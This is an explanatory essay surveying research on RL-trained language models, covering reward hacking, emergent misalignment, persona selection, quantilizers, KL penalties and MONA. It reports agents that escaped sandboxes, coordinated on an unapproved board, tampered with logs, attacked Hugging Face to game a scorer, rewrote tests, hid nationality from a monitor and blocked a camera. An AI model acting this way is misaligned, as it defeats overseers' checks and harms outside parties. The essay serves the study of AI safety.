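METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable, and it thinks the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation some cheating and fabrication by the model.

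METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its models closely and not training them on their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

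The following month, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

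One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the sequence in a summary with the same title (2026). Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of the report by the company noze, METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack to learn how the scorer worked. If so, the agents broke into an outside company to try to get a better score.

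This looks a lot like the single-minded pursuit of results that Byrnes warns about, but the investigation didn't establish that RL had caused it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wanted deeper investigations of such incidents to find out whether the behaviour came from particular RL runs and whether the developer's remedies would work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their RL that summer. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused RL for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions on a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that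 involved tools. It promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards.

The companies evidently took these risks seriously, but the September pause covered far more than RL, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI blamed RL in particular. There is also no comparable system trained only by imitation, because all of today's leading models combine pretraining with RL. RL is part of why they can work on their own for days. A purely pretrained model couldn't have carried out this attack even if it had been just as likely to attempt it. Developers also give capable agents more tools and time, which creates more opportunities to misbehave.

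*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple artificial worlds designed to test the safety of RL agents. It concludes that capable models will exploit an imperfect measure of success whenever they optimise for it, that particular training choices aren't the cause, and that RL doesn't correct the problem. If that is right, an imitator could also exploit a score it was given to maximise.

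### Bad examples can do it too

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied whether cheating starts with RL or with the fine-tuning that comes before it. Their models had to combine several numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the problem file and the test file. A model could pass the test by solving the arithmetic, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. RL rewarded the model for passing the test, and the researchers checked the arithmetic separately.

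With RL alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although cheating would have earned the same reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that hadn't cheated on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only answers that passed the test, a common way to select good examples, but about 190 of these had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. Several started cheating within 100 steps of RL training, and one 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on 96% of problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not start cheating.

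The examples also affected how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller model that had learned to cheat through RL alone changed the target instead.

The imitation stage introduced a fault that appeared in 1.2% of the examples, and the RL stage made it the model's usual behaviour. The bad examples came from a model that OpenAI had trained with RL, so they are weak evidence about imitating people.

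Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly without any further RL. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model almost never did this. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

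A simple contrast between safe imitation and dangerous RL is hard to maintain, because a model fine-tuned with the imitation objective gave hostile answers that weren't in its fine-tuning examples. However, those examples showed an assistant secretly harming its users by giving them insecure code, and few developers would choose to imitate such an assistant. When the user in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model didn't become hostile, even though the assistant's code was the same.

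### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why the user's request makes such a difference. To predict human text during pretraining, a model has to learn to write in the voices of many kinds of character, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Each training example then gives the model evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

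Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful Assistant as 1,000 times more likely than a malicious one. A malicious Assistant secretly adds a security flaw half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time (all invented numbers). Each flawed example makes the malicious Assistant 50 times more likely relative to the helpful one. After three examples, the malicious Assistant is 125 times more likely than the helpful one. If the user asks for the flaw, both would add it, so the examples provide no evidence of malice.

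Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning works exactly like this calculation. But the general idea explains other odd results. When researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it also began saying that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

The same idea suggests a way to make RL safer. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique developers call inoculation prompting, it still cheated but became far less misaligned in other ways. The reward was the same with or without the prompt, so some of the danger must come from what the model learns about the kind of character that would earn it.

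Some misconduct may also come from human writing. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a sentence about concealing a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world, and Claude's later training seems unlikely to have rewarded making them. Other researchers found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

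Other cases are harder to trace to one source. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it lied in negotiations and agreed with competitors to fix prices. It may have learned to do this from RL, or from the many human accounts of businesses that do the same.

### Would a human-like character survive more RL?

If the persona selection model holds, developers can predict an assistant's behaviour largely by understanding its character. Marks and colleagues aren't sure how complete the model is. RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human character, as it did in AlphaGo Zero. They expect that much larger amounts of later training will give language models more opportunity to develop such behaviour.

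If developers reward a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters had that aim.

One experiment suggests that training after pretraining already affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to ask a probability question or request help poisoning a city's water. The model had to complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. It chose the side for the probability question 88% of the time and the side for the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across many versions of this experiment, the pretrained model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

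*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it will fail for superintelligent AI. A friendly robot doesn't kick aside a baby who is between it and the coffee machine, because its model has learned what a friendly person would do. A superintelligent system would face choices involving concepts that no person in its training text had, so it would have to work out what its character would want. The essay argues that huge amounts of RL on programming and mathematics probably wouldn't lead it to the values that people would reach by growing wiser in their own way.

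One reader pointed out that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison depends on how they did it. Another expected a model's motives to persist as its abilities grew, because it would never have to invent a new character. He was more worried about a character that had been hiding its resentment and would stop hiding it once it had enough power. A third thought developers needed only trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability that could then work on the harder problem.

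So far, the character seems to have held up well. Developers substantially increased later training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find that the persona selection model became less useful. In early 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, told Byrnes that using coding agents had made him slightly less worried. The agents worked for hours and then stopped to wait for instructions, whereas he had expected even simple tasks to lead capable AI to seek much more control. Byrnes replied that he expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI.

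He also doubts that training a good character would keep working indefinitely. A model that writes "I will be honest" tends to be honest afterwards because people who write such things usually are. If everyone in the training text who promised honesty then lied, the model would learn to lie after making the same promise. He argues that the further RL takes a model from human text, the less developers can assume that its words mean what they would mean coming from a person. One of his readers replied that developers could continue character training alongside RL, and thought it more likely than not that this would keep the models nice.

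## Can reinforcement learning be held close to human behaviour?

Byrnes expects RL to become less trustworthy as it takes a model further from human text. Developers could respond by limiting that distance. The system would still look for actions that score well, but only among those a person might take or would approve before seeing the results.

### Picking from the best human plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit of this kind, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI whose only task is to make money on the stock market. A system that maximises profit would choose the most profitable trading plan it could find, whatever the side effects, including a market crash. A quantilizer starts with the plans that human traders might make, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one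 at random from the best fraction $q$.

If $\pi_H(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose plan $a$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_H(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for a person. So for any measure of harm $c$ that is never negative,

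$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_q}[c(a)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}[c(a)].$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.01 and one in a million of the plans that human traders choose would crash the market. The quantilizer then chooses such a plan at most one time in 10,000, and reaches that rate only if all such plans are among the most profitable 1%. The developers don't need to know which plans are dangerous, as long as people seldom choose them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A maximiser would search the heap for the apple with the best score, which might be the rotten one.

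A quantilizer gives much less protection against common human faults. Staff at the travel company falsely confirm a booking 1% of the time, and this reply gets the highest ratings. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would send a false confirmation to 10% of customers and a refund to the other 90%. With $q = 0.01$, it would send a false confirmation to all of them.

### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers one choice, but a working system makes many. If each choice carries the same risks as in the trading example, and the risks are independent, they add up as follows.

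| Choices | Chance that a person causes a crash | Highest chance with the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

The guarantee is even weaker when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, and a person would make each with 1% probability. She would make all three one time in a million. If each trade is in the top 1% when its turn comes, the quantilizer makes all three every time. Over $n$ separate choices, the quantilizer can make a sequence at most $(1/q)^n$ times as likely as it was for the person, which is a million times for three choices when $q$ is 1%.

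Choosing a complete plan at the start avoids this, because the factor of $1/q$ then applies only once. But the result is only about as good as the best of 100 human plans, and a month-long project may need something that nobody would think of in 100 tries.

A crude quantilizer is easy to build. Developers can have an imitator write 100 plans and carry out the highest-scoring one, which makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be under the imitator alone. If $q$ is one in a million, the imitator has to write about a million plans, which takes a lot of computation. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one writer called training a quantilizer an open problem.

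The designer also has to choose $q$ and the starting distribution, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes as difficult. An imitator is an obvious source of human-like plans, but a quantilizer can make the imitator's errors more frequent. If one in a thousand of the imitator's replies is something no employee would send, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could send such replies 10% of the time.

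### The penalty used for language models

Developers of language models often use a softer limit. They start RL from a base policy, usually the model that imitation produced, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. This is reverse KL, so the penalty is heavy for actions that the base policy would almost never take. The policy with the best total is

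$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Different values of $\beta$ give these results for the hotel complaint, with the staff's behaviour as the base policy. The fourth reply, which disputes the complaint, stays below 2%.

| $\beta$ | Refund | Another hotel | False confirmation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 22% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 9% | 20% | 0.52 |
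| 0.05 | 15% | 1% | 85% | 3.50 |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the model lie usually rather than occasionally. A developer who could see the lies would raise $\beta$ again, but one who saw only the ratings would think the model had improved. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar complaint about KL penalties in general. They say the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect reward hacking, and that the divergence doesn't measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

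Logarithms also make large changes in probability look small. If the base policy gives an event probability $p$, making that event certain costs at least

$$\ln(1/p)$$

nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. With a budget of 20 nats, $p$ can be as low as $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. An agent can therefore spend 20 nats to guarantee something that the base policy would do about twice in a billion attempts. Spread over a reply of 500 tokens, this is an average of only 0.04 nats per token.

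A KL budget is also a looser limit than a quantilizer's because it restricts only an average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.37$ can diverge from its base by about one nat, but it would keep the probability of the two-in-a-billion event below six in a billion. An agent that only has to stay within one nat on average could raise that probability to 6%.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. An agent allowed a distance of 0.05 could take a disastrous action 5% of the time even if the base policy would never take it. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

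### Close to the imitator, far from the person

That protection depends on the base policy giving zero probability to actions the person would never take. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a good imitator can't do this in new situations. Imitation training keeps the divergence from the person to the imitator small, and the penalty does the same for the divergence from the agent to the imitator. But neither limits the divergence from the agent to the person, which is infinite if the agent copies even one action that the imitator takes rarely and the person never would.

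Their main result concerns the ideal predictor that weighs every possible program. Suppose it has learned from staff records that end in 2030. The rules "act like the staff" and "act like the staff until 2031, then do whatever gets the highest ratings" both fit these records perfectly. The second rule is longer, so the predictor gives it less weight, but no record from before 2031 can reduce that weight further. If the second rule takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, its weight is at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first rule's.

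An imitator left to itself would almost never follow the second rule. An RL agent can seek it out, because following it earns more reward, and the cost is at most about

$$\Delta \ln 2$$

nats. If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits (an invented figure), the cost is about 693 nats. This sounds like a lot, but the agent pays it only once. An agent that writes a million tokens could afford it with an allowance of less than 0.001 nats per token.

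Any simple event that has never happened before could take the place of the new year in this example. More training data leaves fewer such events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the decline is extremely slow. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. If the agent would get the highest reward by taking control of the reward, it could behave normally until something new happened and then take control, even though none of the people it was meant to resemble would do so.

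The proof needs an ideal predictor that nobody can run, and it assumes an agent clever enough to find such a strategy.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral, which played a student in a written conversation and also served as the base policy. An RL agent played the teacher. After each reply from the student, another program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

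The researchers first tried the usual penalty with a fixed $\beta$. When $\beta$ was low, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, and when $\beta$ was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned much. They therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies take up very little of the 256 tokens, so the teacher could collect many of them. In an invented example, 30 empty replies would earn 15 points, while six delighted ones could earn at most 6. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of the 20 nats early on to establish the silence, and continuing it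 used almost none.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent couldn't make the silence reliable, but it used nearly all of the budget trying. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
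| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget was unchanged, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. The average divergence per token fell, which would have suggested fewer empty replies. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead.

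They also doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations, which is roughly the frequency of the rarest behaviour that 10 nats can make certain. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the model's training text.

This is good evidence that RL can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's. But the reward was crude, and silence is very different from seizing control. The theory also requires that the best strategies are generally simple to describe, and the experiment didn't show this.

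### Asking for help as a base policy

Their remedy is to use the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2021 as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability from any of its plausible models. As long as the true model of the person is among them, this is never higher than her own probability, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{person}).$$

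Any agent that stays within a budget of the cautious imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person. If she would never take an action, the agent can't take it either. In the rule about 2031, the true model gives the new behaviour zero probability, so the agent can't adopt it, however many other models allow it.

The protection can also prevent the agent from acting without help. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.89, acting without help uses at least $-\ln 0.89$, or 0.12 nats, of the agent's allowance. If the models disagree so much that the probabilities add up to 0.001, it uses at least 6.9 nats. When acting would exceed the allowance, the agent has to ask a person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator, and they are reluctant to rely on the rougher version, which uses several networks, when a mistake could be catastrophic.

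*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* describes another theoretical agent that hands control to a person. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might bring a very large loss. A safe mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted reward falls below a threshold. The paper proves that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor, and that the agent won't cause any event of a certain simple kind before a mentor has. It can therefore learn to do well without being the first to try something drastic, but this proof too is about an idealised agent.

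### Do rewards reach further than examples?

Readers of the 2025 paper disagreed about whether staying close to human behaviour gives up too much. One argued that if developers can tell which results deserve a reward in a new situation, they can probably also tell what normal behaviour there would look like. Another thought people can judge results in many more situations than they can judge behaviour. He could confidently reward an AI for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if he couldn't imagine taking the same steps himself. He thought the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves.

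Limiting how far a system can depart from human behaviour might keep it from playing moves like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would play such a move at most 1% of the time. Playing it with certainty would add 9.2 nats of KL divergence from human play, so a limit of 20 nats for the whole game would allow two such moves.

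The second reader seems right that people can recognise a cure for malaria without knowing how to find one. But a reward for curing malaria also has to account for every unexpected way of reducing the number of reported cases. The rules of Go determine whether a strange move was good, but a strange plan for treating patients that scores well may be a discovery or a trick. Cohen and colleagues accept lower performance to avoid the tricks. They hope for ability somewhat beyond human level and say they have no route to the very best performance.

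*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says, by contrast, that making agents optimise less strongly would significantly reduce performance everywhere, including on harmless tasks, and that the benefit probably wouldn't justify the loss. It sees more promise in limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning.

### Rewarding steps before their results are known

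MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies such a limit. Ordinary RL reinforces an early action if it leads to reward later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, $r^I$, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, $r^A$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\right].$$

In MONA, the overseer judges each action before seeing what it leads to, an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agent. MONA targets tricks that need at least two steps, in which the agent first sets up a reward and then collects it.

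Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. If the task is to recognise triangles with two equal sides, the first model can write ten tests that all use such triangles, and a program that always answers "true" will pass.

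The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. As an invented example, suppose the tests score 0.9 for correctness whether they are varied or easy, and the code passes 60% of varied tests and all of the easy ones. Under ordinary RL, the total reward is $0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69$ with varied tests and $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$ with easy ones, so training favours easy tests. MONA leaves out the code reward when training the first step, so both kinds of test earn 0.09 and training doesn't favour the easy ones. In the experiment, the model trained with ordinary RL did learn to write easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

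In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained by ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to her income, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money to spare. It scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. MONA reached roughly the best score possible from the permitted information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary RL model's accuracy fell sharply and MONA's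 didn't.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data the original researchers released and adds a new test in which a trained model replaced the perfect overseer.

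| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best trained overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row shows how much MONA depends on the overseer. Heath points out that an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so never cheating is weak evidence that it is safe. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs.

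### What MONA gives up

An overseer who judges steps by their results can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each loan summary according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this helped the copy decide. The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible in advance. In the grid, letting the agent plan further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera, although planning further ahead helped when the overseer's judgements were inaccurate.

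MONA can't prevent a trick that fits into one step. The agent could still flatter a user, persuade the overseer that a bad action is good, or write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It could also set up a trick by accident, for example by writing easy tests, which even the first-step reward favours if they are slightly more likely to be correct. MONA removes a reason to learn long schemes, but a model may already have learned them from its pretraining text or elsewhere.

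In theory, MONA can do better than imitation. If the overseer accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that picks the action with the best prediction does at least as well as the expert. If the overseer could perfectly predict the results of the best possible play, the agent would find the best strategy. In practice, the agent learns only actions whose value the overseer can recognise, so it would probably never find AlphaGo's 37th move. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They didn't recommend it for the early 2025 systems, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

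*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still lists MONA in 2026 among the methods against deception over several steps, but published tests remain small, and the two language-model environments had only two steps each. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days. Overseeing such work would mean judging thousands of steps without waiting to see where they led. People couldn't judge every step, so a trained model would have to judge most of them, and the agent could then get each action approved by exploiting that model's mistakes.
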